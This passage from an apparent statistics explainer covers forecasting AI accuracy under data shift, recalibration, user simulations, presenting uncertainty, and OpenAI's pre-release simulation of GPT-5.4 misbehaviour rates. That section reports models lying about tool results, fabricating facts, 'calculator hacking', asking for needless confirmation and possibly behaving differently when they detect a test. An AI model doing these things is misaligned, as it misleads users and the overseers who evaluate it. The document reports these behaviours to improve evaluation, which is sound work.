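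The bound can be too loose to help when the change is large and sudden. In the example with 100 letters, δ is 0.4, so the bound on the ordinary interval's loss is 63 points, but the actual loss is about 9. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives generally tighter bounds based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Both bounds depend on the errors of the new cases, which the insurer can't measure without marking some of those cases.

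### Why these methods miss a changed chance of success

Importance weights depend only on the cases' recorded features. If System A's accuracy on complex claims falls from 60% to 45% for a reason the insurer doesn't record, the weights stay at 0.5 and 3. The reweighted estimate also stays at 74%, with an interval from 68% to 80%, while the true accuracy is 65%. Barber and colleagues' bound accounts for this kind of change only as a possible loss of coverage. Giving more weight to recent cases helps once the insurer has marked some claims from after the change.

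Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that no method can guarantee calibrated forecasts from graded old cases and ungraded new ones unless it assumes some limit on how the chance of success can change. Their proof compares two situations in which the new cases look identical, but the system succeeds a quarter of the time in one and three quarters of the time in the other. Any method receives the same data in both and must give the same forecast, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points in at least one of them.

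They also tested reweighting on language models that judge other models' answers and state a probability that each answer is right. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0. When they strongly changed the mix of cases, reweighting reduced the score from 0.324 to 0.256. When they changed the chance of success instead, the score was about 0.31 with or without reweighting.

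Reweighting also made no difference between real tasks, such as mathematics problems and summaries, where the score was 0.362 with or without it. The classifier could tell the tasks' texts apart almost perfectly, so there was no overlap. After Afrin and Shihab limited the extreme weights, as is common, the effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. The effective sample size can therefore be high because there was nothing useful to reweight, even when the old and new cases differ.

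### Language models after a shift

Intervals can fail even when the mix of cases stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same and changed only the settings used to run the models. They tested eight small language models, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, prediction sets meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time when the calibration settings matched those in use. When the settings didn't match, the sets contained the correct answer 63.9% of the time on average, and 50.8% of the time in the worst mismatch.

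These figures are for models running at low precision and a temperature of 0.5. A lower temperature makes a model put more probability on its most likely answer. If the right answer is a different one, a cut-off chosen at a higher temperature will often exclude it. The effect varied, and some mismatches raised coverage above the target. An operator who has to change settings can calibrate separately for each and use the cut-off that excludes the fewest answers, though this makes the sets larger. Otherwise, the insurer should both calibrate and test with the settings it will use.

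Forecasts of success also become less reliable on new tasks, as ADeLe's did on new benchmarks. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, as earlier evidence that calibration often gets worse when the data shift.

Newer training methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. *CALIBER* (2026) describes language models trained on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, but noticeable errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports calibration error on languages other than those used for calibration. The error was 0.14 for the probabilities that models assigned to their own words, and 0.08 for a method that learned from agreement between repeated answers.

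Correcting the overall success rate is not always enough. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines forecasts of whether an agent will succeed, applied to models left out of the training data. Some large errors remained even after the researchers adjusted the forecasts using each model's true success rate, and the forecasts for GPT-5 mini were still off by 14 points.

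Label shift is one of the easier shifts to correct. The share of cases with each true answer changes, but cases with the same true answer look the same as before. For example, the insurer might receive a larger share of valid claims, while valid and invalid claims each look the same as before. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports how text classifiers perform when the mix of categories changes. The calibration error of one classifier, DeBERTa-v3-large, rose by no more than about one point. A correction that estimates the new shares from unlabeled cases gave the lowest errors for most systems.

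Afrin and Shihab tried a similar correction between different tasks, and it made the forecasts worse in 49% of cases. The correction assumes that tasks differ only in their share of right answers, which was false. The insurer's change of mix would break the same assumption, because 86% of the claims System A gets right were simple in the test, but only 51% are simple in use.

### Estimating accuracy from unmarked cases

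Researchers have also tried to estimate accuracy in use without labeling new cases. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence. The analyst picks a threshold so that the share of test cases with confidence above it equals the accuracy on the test. The share of new cases above the same threshold is the estimate of accuracy in use. On several image and other datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

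For System A, the insurer would choose a confidence threshold that 440 of the 500 old claims exceed. If 740 of 1,000 new claims exceeded it, the estimated accuracy would be 74%. The method works if confidence falls when accuracy does. If new policy wording made complex claims harder but System A remained just as confident, the estimate would stay at 74% even if its true accuracy were 65%.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares a language model's performance with its perplexity at different points in training. Perplexity is higher when the model gives a text lower probability. On familiar data, lower perplexity went with better performance, with a correlation of −0.94. On data unlike the training data, the most accurate version of the model had one of the highest perplexities.

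Another approach uses several models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted many image models' accuracy on an ordinary test against their accuracy on shifted data, and the points often lay close to a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) adds that when they do, the rate at which pairs of models agree also follows a line, usually with nearly the same slope and intercept. Since measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, an analyst can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy on the shifted data.

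The straight-line relation does not always hold. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation for some artificially distorted images and for a data set of tissue samples. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relation can become negative, so that models with better test scores do worse after the shift. This can happen when the training data contain wrong answers and the cases also have many irrelevant features. A model can use the irrelevant features to memorise the wrong answers, which lowers its accuracy slightly on the original data but a lot when those features change.

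A strong relation between test scores can also be less informative than it looks, because better models tend to do better on every test. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) therefore removes the part of language models' results on shifted tests that their accuracy on the original test explains, and only then compares results across the shifted tests. A buyer choosing among systems with similar public scores needs to know the part that remains.

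Models can also agree on wrong answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement may rise after a shift even when the predictions are consistently wrong. It proposes checking against a separate model trained on large and varied data, and this improved the estimates in most comparisons. The check is weaker if the separate model makes the same mistakes, as language models from the same developer often do.

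#### Intervals for these estimates

All these methods give a single number. In *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*, Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) added intervals to such estimates. One model estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled cases, and a second model predicts how large the error of that estimate will be. To train the second model, they created shifts in other data sets and measured the errors of the resulting estimates. For example, they chose mostly cases with high values of one feature for the test and mostly cases with low values for use.

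They tried this on 15 data sets in table form, each time training on the other 14. To compare intervals, they used a cost that rises when an interval is too narrow to contain the true accuracy and also when it is wider than necessary. For one way of estimating accuracy, the average costs were:

| Interval | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error | 2.41 |
| Standard error, rescaled using the artificial shifts | 1.77 |
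| Second model | 1.33 |

More than half of the improvement came from widening or narrowing the ordinary interval to match the errors seen under earlier shifts. The insurer could do something similar by splitting its old claims by branch or season, predicting the accuracy on one part from the others, and recording the errors. But Elder and colleagues created only changes in the mix of cases, so their intervals don't account for changes in the system's chance of success on a given kind of case.

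#### Language models as markers

The insurer could also have a language model mark the new claims. Suppose a judge model accepts 90% of System A's right recommendations and 20% of its wrong ones, as measured on claims that handlers have marked. If it accepts 65.5% of the recommendations in use, the corrected estimate of accuracy is

(0.655 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 65%

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction. In simulations, the correction, unlike most of the other methods, stayed unbiased when accuracy differed between the calibration cases and the new ones. It would therefore detect the fall to 65% that reweighting missed.

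The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the new policy wording also made the judge less accurate, so that it accepted 40% of the wrong recommendations, the judge would accept 72.5% of all recommendations. The corrected estimate would be 75%, and the insurer would conclude that only the mix had changed.

### Recalibrating on a small sample from use

The insurer can avoid these assumptions by marking some cases from use and adjusting its forecasts to match the results. The simplest common method is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every forecast by the same number *T* and is unrelated to a model's temperature setting. For example, a forecast of 88% has log-odds of 1.99, and a *T* of 1.9 reduces that to 1.05, or 74%. Temperature scaling can't move a forecast from one side of 50% to the other. Platt scaling removes this limit by multiplying the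 log-odds by one number and adding another, but the insurer then has to estimate two numbers from the same data.

Recalibrating a model on the cases tested often fails when the cases in use differ. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which covers models that classify satellite images, temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the calibration error on very cloudy ones essentially unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after). *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that image models recalibrated on ordinary images can be worse calibrated under severe shifts than models that were not recalibrated.

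Afrin and Shihab compared using old cases with using new ones to recalibrate eight small judge models. They moved each judge between eight tasks, giving 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task, and counted how often recalibration worsened the Brier score on the new task.

| Recalibration | Average ECE | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | – |
| Platt scaling on the old task | 0.37 | 34% |
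| Temperature scaling on the old task | 0.28 | 13% |
| Platt scaling on 16 cases from the new task | 0.26 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 cases from the new task | 0.25 | 9% |

Platt scaling clearly benefited from using 16 marked cases from the new task. The advantage is less certain for temperature scaling, because the 95% intervals for the last column largely overlap, running from 2% to 26% with old cases and from 0% to 24% with new ones. The judges were badly calibrated to begin with, and an error of 0.25 is still large. The contrast was similar for a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Platt scaling on old tasks made its forecasts worse on average, while using 16 new cases didn't make them worse in any of the 56 combinations.

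Temperature scaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't help handlers tell wrong recommendations from right ones. It can also change which forecasts fall below a fixed threshold. When Afrin and Shihab used Platt scaling fitted on other tasks and kept a threshold of 50%, the average cost per decision rose from 0.51 to 0.73 because the system withheld many more answers. The insurer should review its thresholds whenever it recalibrates.

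Sixteen claims can improve a set of forecasts, but they give only a rough estimate of accuracy. If System A gets about 74% of new claims right, samples of different sizes would give these Wilson intervals:

| Marked claims from use | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 51% to 90% |
| 50 | 37 | 60% to 84% |
| 200 | 148 | 68% to 80% |

With 50 claims, the insurer could rule out that accuracy was still 88%, but with 16 it could not. A random sample of 200 gives about the same interval as reweighting all 500 old claims, and the sample's interval remains valid even if the chance of success has changed.

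To find out which kind of change has occurred, the insurer should compare accuracy on the same kind of claim before and after. Suppose it marks 100 complex claims from use and System A gets 45 right. Accuracy has fallen 15 points from 60%, with a 95% margin of about 14 points, so the evidence that the chance of success has changed is only just clear. With 50 such claims, the margin would be about 17 points, and the same fall could be due to chance.

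## Forecasts compared with behaviour after release

The insurer can mark cases from use only after it has started using System A. A developer releasing a model to millions of people wants a forecast beforehand and can check it afterwards. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often it would misbehave in each of 20 ways in ChatGPT. After the release, they measured how often it did (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

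### Replaying real conversations

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the previous model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another language model, with fixed instructions, mark the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share it marks is the forecast.
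5. After release, mark replies from real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

Because the cases come from real use, their mix is close to what the new model will receive. The model is also less likely to detect that it is being tested, and detecting a test could change its behaviour. A language model asked to identify tests flagged at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It flagged simulated conversations at a rate much closer to that for real conversations.

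Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They left out business customers, API use and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as harassment. Most of the other nine cover deception or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results.

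The researchers registered their first forecasts before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts are therefore a fair test of the method, although the team finished them after the release.

### Forecasts and outcomes

These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
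|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose to 21 times the forecast.

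Williams and colleagues also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, which gives 60 pairs of forecast and outcome. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the actual rates.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and this wide range raises the correlation, as a wide range also does in the regressions on models released years apart. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would not change.

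Predicting the direction of change is a harder test. OpenAI also tests its models on "challenging prompts", real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and these tests cover nine of the 20 categories. Over the three releases, rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

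With only 13 cases, the Wilson intervals are wide (67% to 99% for the simulation and 29% to 77% for the prompts). But both methods were tested on the same cases, and the simulation was right in every case where the prompts were right, as well as in five others. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any prompt, so the prompts could not show a change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

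### Comparison with simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered the main hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of cases. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66), so the results do not support the hypothesis.

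A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely determine this average. Compared with the other method, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts and best on lying about tools. It would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. With a different set of behaviours, either method could easily have the better average.

The simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Singling out the categories that changed favours the simulation, because those are the ones where a no-change forecast does badly. A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change, but could still use the simulation as a warning, since a no-change forecast can never predict an increase such as a tripling in the rate of lying about tools.

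The challenging prompts need a further step before they can give a rate. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, while only 0.06% of its replies in use contained harassment. To convert one into the other, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category,

log(rate in use) = *α* × log(failure rate on the prompts) + *β*

using GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Three models leave one degree of freedom after estimating two parameters. The multiplier *t* for a 95% prediction interval would then be 12.7, compared with 2.23 for the insurer's twelve systems, so an interval for GPT-5.4 would usually be too wide to use.

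The single values from these lines were sometimes far off. For non-violent wrongdoing, the line forecast 0.7 per 100,000 and the simulation forecast 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4. The simulation beat the lines in six of the nine categories and on the average score (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the lines after seeing the outcomes.

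### Errors from the test environment and from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not reproduce ChatGPT exactly, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, using openings from GPT-5.4's own conversations. Write *F* for the original forecast, *G* for the rate in the second simulation and *U* for the rate in use. Then

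*F*/*U* = (*F*/*G*) × (*G*/*U*)

The first ratio is the error from changed conversations, because the model and the test environment are the same in both simulations. The second is the error from the environment. Suppose *F* is 45, *G* is 30 and *U* is 60. Using older conversations multiplies the forecast by 1.5 and the environment halves it, so the forecast is only 25% too low. A developer that looked only at the total error would miss the twofold error from the environment.

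For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed conversations can therefore explain only a small part of the error on calculator hacking, and the environment must account for a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tools are a harder problem because an agent's next step may depend on a file or website that has changed since the original conversation, and a developer cannot safely let an unreleased agent act on live systems.

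One solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 records of programming work by OpenAI staff. They gave the imitator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, examples of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. They then asked another model to tell the real ending of a record from a simulated one. It chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitator worked without these aids.

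Rates can also change while one model is in use. For the typical category, rates varied more within one model's period of use than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during those periods. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

The insurer could separate its own errors in the same way. After a few months of use, it would rerun System A in the test set-up on claims the system had already handled. Any difference between the test accuracy and the accuracy in use on those claims would come from the set-up, not the choice of claims.

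### Intervals from past forecast errors

Williams and colleagues give single forecasts without prediction intervals, but split conformal prediction can produce an interval from their 20 errors for GPT-5.4. The method works with errors measured as factors as well as in points. Each category's factor is the larger of forecast/outcome and outcome/forecast. For 90% coverage, 0.90 × 21 is 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the interval runs from the forecast divided by the 19th smallest factor to the forecast multiplied by it.

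| Coverage | Error used | Factor for the simulation | Factor for no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17th of 20 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 19th of 20 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| 95% | 20th of 20 | 21 | 5.1 |

The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods. If the simulation forecast 10 cases per 100,000, the 90% interval would run from about 3 to 35, and the 95% interval from 0.5 to 207. The 95% interval is this wide only because of calculator hacking. With just 20 errors, we can't tell whether errors this large happen once in 20 forecasts or once in 200.

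The simulation's seven largest errors were all underestimates, which a symmetric interval does not reflect. An analyst can instead sort the ratios of outcome to forecast, of which the smallest is 0.67 and the second largest is 3.5. A new ratio has an 18 in 21 chance of falling between these two, so the 86% interval for a forecast of 10 runs from 6.7 to 35. The upper end matters most to developers worried about harm.

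These guarantees require the new error to be exchangeable with the old ones. That is plausible for another behaviour measured at the same release, but less so for the next model, because one fault in the simulation can affect many categories at once. If all the errors at a release rose and fell together, the three releases would count as only three observations, which could guarantee at most 75% coverage. Fixing the software should also make future errors smaller, but we can't tell from the old record by how much.

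The factors do not transfer to another developer's system, which has its own users, tools and test software, but outsiders can try the method with public conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that 95% of forecasts from WildChat fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 11, of the rate in use. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 would therefore have a range of about 0.9 to 110 per 100,000. Both checks covered only OpenAI's models, and WildChat may suit those models better than other developers' models.

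The method cannot currently detect very rare failures reliably. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

OpenAI writes that developers could use deployment simulation to forecast any property of a model in use. The insurer could record its own accuracy forecast each time it adopts or updates a system, then measure the accuracy in use. It would need nine pairs of forecast and measured accuracy for a 90% interval.

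### Agents on hidden problems

In the planning track of the CODS 2025 competition for industrial maintenance agents, the 20 teams ranked in roughly the same order on hidden problems as on public ones, but their average score fell from 54.0% to 42.7%. *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, published in June 2026, presents this drop as its strongest evidence that agents' public scores poorly predict their performance in use.

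Part of the fall may come from how the organisers chose the entries. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* reports that they took each team's best public submission. The best of several submissions usually owes some of its score to luck, so it tends to score lower on new problems even if those problems are no harder.

Each phase also had only 11 problems, so one problem was worth about 9 points, and the average drop of 11.3 points was little more than one problem. Three of the leading planning entries had public scores between 71% and 73%, and hidden scores of 45%, 55% and 64%. All the teams faced the same hidden problems, so adding more teams would not have shown whether those 11 happened to be unusually hard.

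*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes judging a benchmark by its predictive validity, meaning the correlation between systems' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on new problems. It suggests three tests: other problems of the same kind, problems about a different type of equipment, and reworded versions of the old problems. It also proposes scoring each system by its average minus penalties for unstable ranks and uneven results. It runs no new experiments and does not specify the penalty weights.

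This definition leaves out the level of the scores. A benchmark that overstated every system's accuracy by 30 points would still have perfect predictive validity. The insurer needs System A to reach a minimum accuracy, so it would also need to know the typical drop in accuracy from benchmark to use and how much that drop varies between systems.

All the teams had to use the same language model, Llama-3-70B, and changed only the instructions or software around it, so the result applies best to other agents built the same way. With a stronger model, a system's performance might drop by a larger or smaller amount on unfamiliar equipment.

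### When people use the system's answers

The outcomes discussed so far have been the system's own output, but often a person decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of that involvement in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The trial ran between August and October 2024 and used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

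Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Each participant read up to two scenarios, said what they would do and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used one of the models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

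| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the groups that used a model, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Without participants, the models scored 94.9% on 1,800 answers, and the ordinary formula gives a margin of about one percentage point for that score. The margin did not help predict the result with participants, which was 60 percentage points lower.

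Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, divided the drop into stages:

| Situation | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model reads the doctors' full scenario | 95% |
| Model answers a single message from a participant | 83% |
| Model has a conversation with a participant | 64% |
| Participant gives a final answer after the conversation | 34% |

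About half of the drop came from what participants told the models and how the conversations went. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out important information. A better benchmark could include such messages. The other 30 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer, and measuring that loss requires human participants. Raman and colleagues warn that the split between the first two stages depends on the order in which they changed the conditions, and that the numbers may not generalise.

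Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing with people, predicted the trial's results. The models' scores on medical licensing exam questions matched to each scenario were largely unrelated to how participants did on that scenario. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from the human participants.

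Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups trustworthy for these models, scenarios and participants. The developer of a new health assistant would need another trial to measure the gap, because newer models may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, and patients who are ill may behave differently from volunteers reading a scenario.

The insurer's claims handlers know far more about claims than the participants knew about medicine, but that expertise may not be enough for them to use System A well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. If handlers make the final decision, the insurer should measure the accuracy of their decisions with and without System A's recommendations.

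### Simulated customers and live results

Trials with people are slow, so developers of customer-service agents often test them with language models playing the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent, built on GPT-5.2, with 451 people acting as customers and with 31 simulated users, using 165 cases from τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of cases with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators, it succeeded more often, in up to 77.8% of cases.

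The simulated customers were more polite, gave more details at once and complained less about mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the customer moved the success rate of an agent built on GPT-4o by nearly 9 points. A forecast from one simulator should therefore have a wider interval than one calculated from the number of simulated conversations alone.

The participants often disagreed with τ-bench's automatic marking. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. A company that had forecast the automatic score perfectly would still have known little about how satisfied its customers would be.

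*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of an agent for card deliveries at Nubank, a digital bank, using 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real customer conversations for each. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. It overstated the worst version's failure score, which was 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 in use.

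The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74. With four versions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.99, and a random ordering would agree with the real one at least this well 17% of the time. There is stronger evidence for which versions were best and worst, because the same ones nearly always came out in those positions when Alcobaça and colleagues resampled the conversations. A simpler simulator, without the first one's detailed planning, ranked the best version last.

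Nubank then used the simulation to choose changes for live tests. A new agent raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human help by 4.9 percentage points (95% interval 4.1 to 5.7). Replacing the agent's language model later raised that share by another 8.8 points (8.0 to 9.7), with no clear change in customer satisfaction.

These live results show that the simulation helped Nubank find improvements, but not how accurately it predicts their size, because the simulated and live tests used different measures. Nubank also reports live results only for changes that had passed the simulation, so nobody knows how many of the rejected changes would have worked. To answer both questions, Nubank would have to try some rejected changes on a small share of customers and record a numerical forecast before each live test.

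## How to word and draw the uncertainty so that readers understand it

The insurer's regression produced two 95% ranges centred on 64%. The range from 51% to 77% is for the average of all systems with a public score of 85%, and the range from 36% to 92% is for System A alone. A manager who did not make the forecast and reads only "64% (51% to 77%)" will probably take the narrower range as the forecast for System A.

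### Experiments on the two intervals

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, measured how much this confusion changes people's decisions. They asked participants on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to imagine competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice and win 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 for the standard one. The standard deviation of a single slide was 15.3 metres for both boulders, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. Renting it raised a player's expected winnings by 17.5 Ice Dollars.

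Participants saw a chart of the two averages with error bars. Some saw 95% confidence intervals calculated from 1,000 slides of each boulder, which reached about one metre either side of the average. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which reached 30 metres. After excluding people who failed an attention check, Hofman and colleagues had 1,743 participants. When the caption described only the interval in the chart, these were the average answers:

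| | Confidence intervals shown | Prediction intervals shown | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most they would pay (Ice Dollars) | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |
| Estimated chance of winning with the special boulder | 86% | 67% | 57% |

The correct payment is calculated for a player who only wants to maximise expected winnings. The two groups differed by 0.57 standard deviations in what they would pay and by 1.29 standard deviations in their estimates of the chance of winning, which is a very large effect for a change of error bars.

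Other participants saw the same charts with a caption that gave both intervals. With the caption, the gap in payments narrowed to 72 versus 54 Ice Dollars, and the gap in estimated chances narrowed to 0.40 standard deviations. A caption therefore helps, but many readers still rely on the interval drawn in the chart.

A second experiment, with 1,830 participants after exclusions, added two displays. One showed the confidence intervals on the same longer axis as the prediction-interval chart. The other was an animation that showed one random slide of each boulder at a time.

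| Display | Most they would pay (Ice Dollars) |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 |
| Confidence intervals on the longer axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animation of single slides | 49 |

Hofman and colleagues then asked participants to lay out 100 slides of each boulder by distance. People who had seen either chart with confidence intervals laid out slides with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, well below the true 15.3. For people who had seen prediction intervals or the animation, the standard deviation was about 17.5 metres. All groups placed the averages correctly, but the confidence intervals had led people to underestimate how much single slides vary.

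Participants who saw prediction intervals still offered about three times what the special boulder was worth. Their answers were close to correct when Hofman and colleagues gave the boulder a much larger advantage, with a 76% chance of winning.

The participants were members of the public playing an invented game. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered, randomized experiments with medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw the same scientific findings with the uncertainty about the averages, with the variation in individual outcomes, or with both. These experts could significantly overestimate treatment effects when they saw only the uncertainty about averages. Seeing both made their judgements more accurate and, on average, left their other impressions of the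 results unchanged. Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting the individual data points next to the estimates whenever possible.

Eckles (2023), in *confusions about inference prediction and probability of superiority*, agrees that experts make this mistake but objects to one of the measures. The "probability of superiority" is the chance that a random outcome with a treatment beats a random outcome without it, but readers can easily mistake it for the share of people whom the treatment helps. Suppose claims handlers write three letters that earn grades of 5, 1 and 3, and System A's letters on the same three claims earn 0, 2 and 4. System A does better on two of the three claims, but its probability of superiority is only one in three, because its letters beat the handlers' in three of the nine possible pairings. Neither figure gives the average grades, which are 2 for System A and 3 for the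 handlers.

The boulder game avoids this problem because a player wants to beat an opponent's separate slide. Eckles also points out that one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an older study of violent video games, had only weak evidence for any effect (*p* = 0.03). A reader of such a study first needs the confidence interval, to judge whether there is an effect. The insurer's report should therefore include both intervals, with an explanation of what each is for.

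Experts also misread error bars that they use in their own work. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005), Belia, Fidler and colleagues asked researchers to move two averages with error bars until the difference between them was just statistically significant. The answers of 473 respondents suggested that many had severe misconceptions and did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard errors. Conventions also differ. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of the journal *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% of error bars showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations and 5% had no explanation. Anyone who draws an error bar should write next to it what it is expected to contain.

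### Drawing the forecast

The insurer has only twelve earlier systems, so it can plot all of them, with public scores along the bottom and claims scores up the side. At a public score of 85%, it can draw the prediction interval for System A as a long bar and the confidence interval for the average as a short one. Readers will see that several systems lie well away from the line. With thousands of points, the dots would overlap and hide the pattern, so a curve showing their distribution would be clearer.

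A quantile dot plot shows a forecast as a small number of equally likely outcomes, so that readers can estimate probabilities by counting. *MetaExplorer* (2023), which describes a tool for combining studies, cites several evaluations in which these plots supported better judgements than intervals did. This one has 20 dots for System A's accuracy on claims, each standing for a 5% chance:

| Accuracy on claims | Equally likely outcomes |
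|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | ● |
| 40% to 50% | ●● |
| 50% to 60% | ●●●●● |
| 60% to 70% | ●●●●●● |
| 70% to 80% | ●●●● |
| 80% to 90% | ● |
| 90% to 100% | ● |

If the insurer needs at least 60%, a manager can count eight dots below that level and conclude that System A has about a 40% chance of falling short. The interval from 36% to 92% does not show that chance directly, and some readers would wrongly assume that every value inside it is equally likely.

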